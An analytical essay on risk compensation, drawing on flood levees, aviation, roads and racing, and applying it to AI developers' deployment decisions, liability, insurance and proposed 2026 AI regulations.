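In Bangladesh, the Jamuna River has had a levee on only one bank since the 1960s. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality along the Jamuna River, Bangladesh* (Ferdous et al., 2020) compared two urban and two rural areas with different levels of protection. The better-protected areas had gained more people and property, and they had higher death rates in the 2017 floods. This is evidence that people both used the better-protected land more and prepared less for floods, but it comes from four places and one year. Governments tend to protect places that they expect to grow, so the levee may not have caused all the growth.

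Levees are sometimes built to allow development. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) reported that most of the benefits American engineers had projected for New Orleans's hurricane defences came from new building that the defences would allow. Those defences failed in 2005. Similarly, a company might build a misuse filter so that it can open a model to the public.

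Dutch experience shows that building behind flood defences need not raise the death toll. A storm in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The country then greatly strengthened its dikes and built storm barriers, and no flood since has killed nearly as many people, although many more now live behind the defences. Dutch standards are also stricter where a breach would do more damage. But seventy years without such a flood can't prove that the expected loss has fallen, because the defences are designed to fail far less than once in seventy years.

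### Why more flying brought fewer deaths

Aviation is the best example of a technology that people used far more while total deaths fell. *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?* (Barnett, 2020) estimated that a passenger's chance of dying on a scheduled flight fell from one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to one in 7.9 million between 2008 and 2017. Airlines carried roughly 400 million passengers a year in the first period and 3 billion in the second. These figures imply that deaths fell from about 1,100 a year to about 380.

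American roads improved less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted about 50,900 deaths in 1966 and 36,400 in 2019, while annual driving grew from 0.93 trillion to 3.26 trillion miles.

| | US roads, 1966 to 2019 | Scheduled flights, 1968–77 to 2008–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in deaths per mile or per boarding | 5-fold | 23-fold |
| Growth in miles or boardings | 3.5-fold | 7.5-fold |
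| Change in total deaths | Down by almost 30% | Down by about two thirds |

Road travel and flights both grew by less than the break-even expansion, the growth that would have cancelled out the safety gains. If safety had caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be about 0.8 for roads and 0.65 for flights. The true response was probably weaker, because rising incomes, larger populations and cheaper fares also led people to travel more. Nobody can tell from these totals how much of the growth was a response to safety.

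Part of the explanation is that airlines gain little from reckless flying, as Trammell argued. They make money by selling more tickets, and passengers are more willing to buy them if flying is safe. Regulators also control how airlines fly much more tightly than how often they fly. Regulators must approve aircraft designs, pilots and maintenance, so an airline that gets better equipment can add flights but can't decide to train its pilots less.

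Accident investigations also use single crashes to make the whole industry safer. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators publish their findings. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The US regulator soon required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which also protected airlines that had never had such a crash.

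This system works less well when many aircraft share a new flaw. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after flight-control software, misled by a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed its nose down. Regulators issued instructions to pilots but let the other aircraft keep flying, and a second one crashed in March 2019 for much the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet only after the second. Airlines lost a lot of money, but the grounding could still prevent more crashes because the failures came months apart. It would have come too late if a single event had made every aircraft fail on the same day.

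### Hedlund's four conditions

In a lecture to an injury prevention conference in 2000, James Hedlund reviewed the evidence for and against risk compensation. According to Vrolix's summary, Hedlund thought four conditions determined whether people compensate for a safety measure. They have to notice the measure, it has to affect them (for example by making a task easier or making them feel safer), they need a motive to change their behaviour, and they must be free to change it.

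The first condition explains why some measures provoke no response. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that better brakes encourage people to drive faster, while a shatterproof windscreen does not. A driver feels the better brakes on every trip but notices the shatterproof glass only in a crash. The other conditions help explain the differences between the fields.

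| | Does it make people feel safer? | Motive to take more risk | Freedom to do so | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drivers with seat belts | Somewhat | Slightly faster trips | Considerable | Little or partial offset |
| Racing drivers with safer cars | Yes | A better chance of winning | Considerable during a race | Partial to full offset |
| Banks that trade loans | Yes | More profit from lending | Limited by capital rules | Thinner buffers and more risky loans |
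| People behind a levee | Yes | Useful land near a river | Large where building rules are weak | More building |
| Airlines with safer aircraft | Yes | Strong for more flights, weak for reckless ones | Large for more flights, small for reckless ones | Many more flights, each much safer |

Airlines show why the conditions should be assessed separately for risk per use and for the amount of use. Pilots showed almost no risk compensation in how they flew, but the number of passengers grew several times over.

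A response can also fade or reverse as perceptions change. Building Speed reports that when Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, insurance claims fell by 40% for about six weeks and then returned to normal. People perceived more danger and drove carefully until they got used to the change. Anyone who studied only the first month would have thought the new arrangement was much safer.

Vrolix also describes six factors that the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik considered important, two of which add to Hedlund's list. The first is that people are more likely to respond to a measure if they were already being careful because of the risk it reduces. For example, drivers slow down on a narrow road and speed up when it is widened. Elvik also expected a stronger response to measures that prevent accidents than to those that only make injuries less severe. Several studies of ordinary drivers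 support this, but the response to the NASCAR neck restraint does not fit, since the restraint does not prevent crashes. Racing drivers crash so often that they may think about injuries in a way that commuters do not.

### The conditions applied to AI developers

An AI developer knows about a filter it builds and tests, while client firms and users may be much less aware of it. If a developer adds a monitor to its own servers without telling a client, the monitor gives the client no reason to grant its agents wider permissions. But users will immediately notice a sandbox that removes most approval requests. To avoid risk compensation by clients, a developer would sometimes do better not to advertise a safeguard, although secrecy would also make the safeguard harder for outsiders to check.

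A tool is most likely to affect a developer that was already being careful, like the driver on Elvik's narrow road. Anthropic says it was in that position when it paused general releases over its misuse classifiers. Elvik's other distinction may not apply to AI, since firms in Choi's model deployed more even when a measure only limited the damage from a breach.

Developers have a strong motive to release AI more widely, because doing so brings in revenue and helps them keep up with rivals. This makes them more like racing drivers or banks than like a commuter who might save two minutes by driving faster. But the motive doesn't always favour riskier conduct, since a developer can also earn more by selling a safe product to more people, as airlines did.

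Developers also have more freedom than airlines. They decide most releases under their own rules, which they can revise. They can expand in several ways at once by adding users, loosening filters, widening permissions and training more capable models. Airlines grew mostly by selling more seats on aircraft that did much the same thing as before.

All four conditions therefore suggest that developers who are already holding back would respond considerably to safety tools, more often by expanding use than by taking less care. The conditions aren't enough to estimate the size of that response. Racing drivers met them about as well as anyone, yet offset about a fifth of the safety improvement in one sport and all of it in another.

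These numbers are hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, road researchers disagreed for decades about whether compensation existed, even with tens of thousands of deaths a year to count, and a study of AI disasters would have almost nothing to count. Second, attackers will look for ways around a new filter, whereas an icy road does not change when brakes improve. The harm per use may therefore rise again even if the developer's behavior stays the same.

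The aviation industry also had time to learn how to make flying safer. Air travel grew 7.5-fold over about forty years, while the risk per boarding fell by an average of 7 to 8% a year. The number of ChatGPT users recently grew by up to 50% in about a year. At that pace, use would grow 7.5-fold in five years, and harm per use would have to fall by a third every year to keep total harm from rising.

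## What developers stand to lose, and rules that limit total risk

How strongly a developer responds to a safety tool depends on what it stood to lose without one. A bank's owners can lose the money they invested. A developer can lose customers, lawsuits and its freedom to operate, and the people who run it could die in a disaster it causes. A developer's reputation depends partly on its rivals.

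| What is at stake | What a working safety tool reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Everyday failures that drive customers away | Loss of customers to a faster or less restricted rival |
| Liability | The number of claims | Claims from failures the tool misses, which may exceed the company's assets |
| Regulatory sanctions | The chance of an incident that alarms a regulator | Sanctions when the tool itself fails, as after the Fable 5 launch |
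| The industry's reputation | The chance that this company damages it | A disaster at a rival |
| The lives and values of staff | Danger from the company's own systems | Danger from everyone else's systems |

Competition already gives developers a reason to prevent everyday failures. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a developer whose chatbot stopped making things up would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Preventing rare catastrophes brings no such reliable reward. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. Those reports predate the pauses and delays of late 2026, but competition still favours tools that prevent everyday failures over tools that prevent rare catastrophes.

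A disaster at one company can also hurt all the others. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a public and regulatory backlash cut the profits of the whole American nuclear industry and slowed its growth. Plant owners realised that they depended on one another's safety and set up an institute to inspect every plant. Fear of a backlash can also lead companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, damaging facts about both began to come out, and other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle.

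A shared reputation gives each company only a weak incentive to prevent disasters. Suppose a disaster at any one of five developers would cost each of them 100, and one of them could spend 30 to cut the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. This would save the five companies a total of 50 on average, but the company that pays would save only 10, so it has no financial reason to spend the 30.

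### Fear of dying in the disaster

Limited liability protects a bank's owners, but no law can protect a developer's staff from a catastrophe that kills people everywhere.

Suppose the people who control a company would gain 10 from a deployment, and a disaster would destroy their stake in the company, worth 20. If they had nothing else to lose, they would deploy whenever the chance of disaster was below 50%. If a disaster would also kill them, and they counted this as a further loss of 80, they would deploy only if that chance was below 10%. The risk to their own lives can therefore restrain developers far more than the risk to their money alone.

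But this works only if they see the risk correctly. If they believe it is a third of its true size, they will deploy at a true risk of up to 30%. They will also accept up to 30% if they judge the risk correctly but value success at 30 instead of 10. If they both underestimate the risk and value success at 30, they will accept a true risk of up to 90%.

People who run AI companies may well value success more than the public does. Trout notes that they describe the race to build human-level AI as one that could decide the future of humanity, and someone who believes this may accept dangers that an ordinary shareholder would not. In 2023, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and Anthropic has kept building stronger models. This does not prove that he is indifferent to the danger, because a company's leaders may expect the same disaster whether or not their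 company takes part, as in the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modelled. Fear of dying would then give them little reason to stay out.

Good intentions are not enough either when many developers decide separately, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning developers each have a dangerous system and an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases its system is about 14% with three developers and about 40% with ten.

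### The dangerous valley in numbers

Even a developer that judges the risk correctly can end up in what Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley", where deployment benefits the developer but not society. Suppose the developer again gains 10 from deployment and loses 100 in a disaster, while society, including the developer, gains 20 and loses 1,000. The developer deploys if the chance of disaster is below 10%, but society benefits only if it is below 2%.

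Suppose a safety tool cuts the chance of harm from 15% to 5%. Without the tool, the developer would hold the system back, and nobody would gain or lose anything. With it, the developer deploys, and on average the developer gains 5 while society loses 30. A better tool that cut the chance to 1% would take the system past the range where the developer gains from deployment but society loses, and society would gain 10 on average.

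If the developer would have deployed anyway, even a modest tool helps. Cutting the chance of disaster from 8% to 4% reduces society's expected loss from 60 to 20. The worst case is a tool that lowers the risk just enough for the developer to deploy, because the chance of disaster is then almost 10% and society's expected loss is almost 80.

Guest and colleagues add that a developer may enter the valley unknowingly if it misjudges how safe its system is. There may also be a valley before release, because a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous while still in training. The same gap between private and public losses then affects the developer's decision about whether to start or continue the training run.

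A rule can close the gap by raising the developer's loss, lowering its gain or taking the decision away from it. In the example, the developer's limit falls to society's 2% if its loss rises from 100 to 500, or if its gain falls from 10 to 2. A windfall clause would lower the gain by making developers share out profits above some very high level, but it would do little about releases that bring only ordinary profits.

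### Making developers pay for harm

Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes is the obvious way to raise its loss, but this makes it too cautious if other people receive half of the benefit. If the developer gains 10 from deploying and would lose 1,000 in a disaster, it would deploy only when the chance of disaster was below 1%. Society as a whole gains 20, so it would accept a chance of up to 2%, and it would miss the deployments between those two limits.

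A more serious problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If the developer's assets are worth 200 and losing them is the only loss it fears, it will deploy at any risk below 5%, no matter how much a court awards in damages.

Trout examined whether AI companies could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to raise the money from investors, who might have refused after a disaster. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, which gives it another way to raise money, but investors might still refuse.

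Trout had expected the main problem to be that developers couldn't pay for accidents, but he concluded that it wasn't. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for market share matters more to them. This is a guess about two people, but it fits the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players responded much more to a rival's last move than to whether their maximum risk was 60% or 90%.

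The type of liability affects how much developers deploy. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose courts accept a certain filter as reasonable care, and each task done with the filter earns the developer 3 cents and causes 5 cents of expected harm. The developer installs the filter, owes nothing and expands as far as it can. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm even though it had taken reasonable care, so it would lose an average of 2 cents per task and would not expand.

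A safety tool is therefore more likely to raise total harm if it protects the developer from claims. Strict liability tracks total exposure more closely, because the damages a developer can expect to pay grow with every use. But it only works if victims can show which company's system harmed them and that company can pay.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that US state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability after the controversy over SB 1047, a Californian bill that did not become law. In a review of one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that without liability for severe harms, a developer would face no consequences for breaching its other duties.

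### Insurance as a form of regulation

Insurance can create moral hazard, but it can also make developers more careful if the insurer inspects them, charges more for greater risks and refuses to cover the worst ones. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurance would help most with catastrophes. Existing policies probably cover most small accidents, but they exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim.

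The effect of compulsory insurance depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the law makes the developer with assets of 200 buy cover for a further 300 of damage. If the premium is 300 times the chance of disaster, the developer's total expected cost is 500 times that chance, and the highest chance it will accept falls from 5% to 2%. If the premium is a flat 2 whatever the risk, that limit falls only to 4%. An insurer could also charge for each extra million tasks, so that the developer pays for wider use before anything goes wrong.

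Trout recommends compulsory catastrophe insurance for developers, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. In a mutual, each developer would have a direct interest in how carefully its rivals behaved. He would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to be strict.

The nuclear industry shows the promise and the limits of this idea. Its mutual insurer sells policies only to members of the inspection institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. But plant owners began to police one another effectively only after Three Mile Island, even though they already had liability insurance and, since 1975, had been legally required to share the cost of one another's major accidents. No insurer can cover human extinction, and an AI developer that the government considers vital to national security may expect public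 help after a disaster, which would weaken the incentive further.

### When safety is profitable

The market may encourage some safety work without new laws. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. Ordinary accidents, such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, cost those firms money. When the provider makes the model safer, the firms save money, and the provider recovers part of the saving through its fees. Since it recovers only part, it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry. The client firms usually spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits, because each can win customers from the others by cutting its own costs.

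The model also implies a kind of risk compensation, because firms sell more when safer AI makes their products cheaper. If the firms are alike, each firm's output is proportional to 1 − c, where c is its cost per unit and 1 is the highest price any customer would pay. Suppose accidents cost 0.4 per unit and everything else, including the provider's fee, costs another 0.4.

| Accident cost per unit | Relative output | Total accident cost |
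|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The first improvement raises the total cost of accidents, and firms have to halve the cost per unit to bring the total back to its original level. This calculation holds the provider's fee constant, but the fee would also change in the full model. The same pattern appeared in Choi's model, but here it occurs even if nobody relaxes a safeguard or widens a permission, because customers buy more of a cheaper product. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results apply only to failures that firms notice and pay for.

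*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced a six-week delay. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution. They may have bought the shares because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption, and they may also have thought that such a short delay would cost the company little. Their reaction to a delay of several years would be a much better test.

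### Approval before release

Licensing moves the final decision from the developer to a regulator. A regulator that applied society's limit of 2% would refuse every system in the valley. Guest and colleagues suggest that a government would be a better judge than the developer, partly because it may gain less from the release. But the regulator needs accurate tests. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that compulsory testing would restrain developers only to the extent that CAISI, the US government's testing body, had the staff and tools to keep up with new models.

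An approval can also go out of date as use grows. Suppose a regulator approves a model with an expected gain to society of 20 and a 1% chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 in damage, which is an expected loss of 10. Use then triples, and the gain rises to 60. The chance of disaster rises to 3%, because there are more occasions for something to go wrong. A disaster would also do three times as much damage, because every copy of the model shares the same flaw. The expected loss is now 3% of 3,000, or 90, so the same model has gone from a net gain of 10 to a net loss of 30. A regulator would notice this only if it reviewed its approval as use grew.

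Governments could also reduce the number of companies able to make such a mistake. Guest and colleagues suggest restricting access to very large computing clusters and protecting models from theft. This would lessen the unilateralist's curse, but it could also concentrate power in a few companies.

### Whether current rules count total exposure

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary. By December, the US Congress had three serious proposals before it, none of them yet law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

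The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version varied its requirements with the developer's size. Size roughly indicates how many people a failure could reach, but requirements based on size do not themselves limit use.

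The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development. The government could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If use of AI kept growing by half each year, it would grow by about 84% in those 18 months.

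Nolan reports that Amodei has proposed another limit on pace, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Such limits give safety research more time, but they do not restrict how many people use existing models.

Developers have also tried to influence where the law sets its threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it already is.

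Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat harm as catastrophic only if it comes from a "single incident". A flaw that killed one person in each of a thousand separate incidents would therefore not qualify. The draft of a broader federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, omits this phrase, so harm spread over many incidents could count as catastrophic. However, a wider definition does not by itself limit total harm.

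Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor who looked at a whole company might notice that its total risk was rising, but noticing the rise would not limit it.

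The European Union's AI Act comes closest to counting exposure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can place other models in this category, and under an annex to the act it must consider how many businesses and individuals use them. Providers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A large number of users can therefore bring a model under stricter duties, but the act does not cap that number.

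| Rule | Status in December 2026 | How far it counts total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Partly: liability could grow with use, and it could limit the pace of capability growth |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Little: approval applies to each model |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Little: the original tied duties to the developer's size |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No limit on the total |
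| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State law | Little: a catastrophe must come from a single incident |
| EU AI Act | Law | Partly: the number of users can trigger stricter duties |

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A rule can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general model and a client firm that adapts it for a particular use. The developer first sets the model's level of safety, and the client can then raise it. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share.

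In a simple version of the model, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the final level is 1. The table shows the results under different minimum levels, assuming the split stays equal and the client takes part whenever it can break even.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Client adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Client's profit |
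|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 from the client | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 from the client | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 from the developer, 1.2 from the client | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When the client has to reach 0.9, the developer can stop spending on safety because it knows the client must make up the difference. The final product is then less safe than it would be with no rule. A stricter rule for the client raises safety but leaves the client with no profit. When the law sets suitable minimums for both companies, the product becomes safer and both earn more than they did without regulation. Without the minimums, each company spends too little because half of the revenue from its safety work goes to the other. The minimums assure each company that the other will do its share.

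This is a form of crowding out, and it could happen with safety tools. If the law made client firms monitor their AI agents but required nothing of the developer, the developer might leave more of the safety work to those firms. Laufer and colleagues found this effect under a wide range of assumptions. Tsoy did not, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost formula and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards for either side raise safety spending, but strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Weak rules could therefore cause crowding out in theory, but it is uncertain whether they would in practice.

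### The costs of limiting use

A cap on use would prevent risk compensation through wider deployment. If a developer is limited to 10 million tasks a year, a filter that halves the harm per task also halves total harm. The cap would also have to cover permissions, because a developer could otherwise respond by giving each agent more power.

A cap can prevent beneficial uses. These might include medical research or defence against cyberattacks, which a simple cap treats like any other use. A developer would probably keep the customers who pay the most, even if other customers' work does more good. A cap also weakens the commercial reason to build better safeguards, because the developer can no longer earn more by making wider use safe.

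Users may also move to less careful suppliers. Suppose a careful developer has 10 million users and causes one harm per million users a year. A cap then forces 4 million of them to leave. If they all stop using AI, total harm falls from 10 to 6. If they all move to a supplier whose system causes five harms per million users, total harm rises to 26. The cap raises total harm if more than a fifth of those who leave move to that supplier. A cap that applied to every supplier would avoid this, but a national government can't easily enforce one against foreign companies or models that people run on their own computers.

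A regulator could instead limit each developer's total expected harm. A developer with an allowance of 100 harms a year could double its use if it halved the harm per use, so it would still have a commercial reason to make its systems safer. Total harm would stay at the limit instead of falling. The regulator would also need a reliable estimate of harm per use, including harm from rare failures that affect many deployments at once, whereas a cap on tasks requires only counting them.
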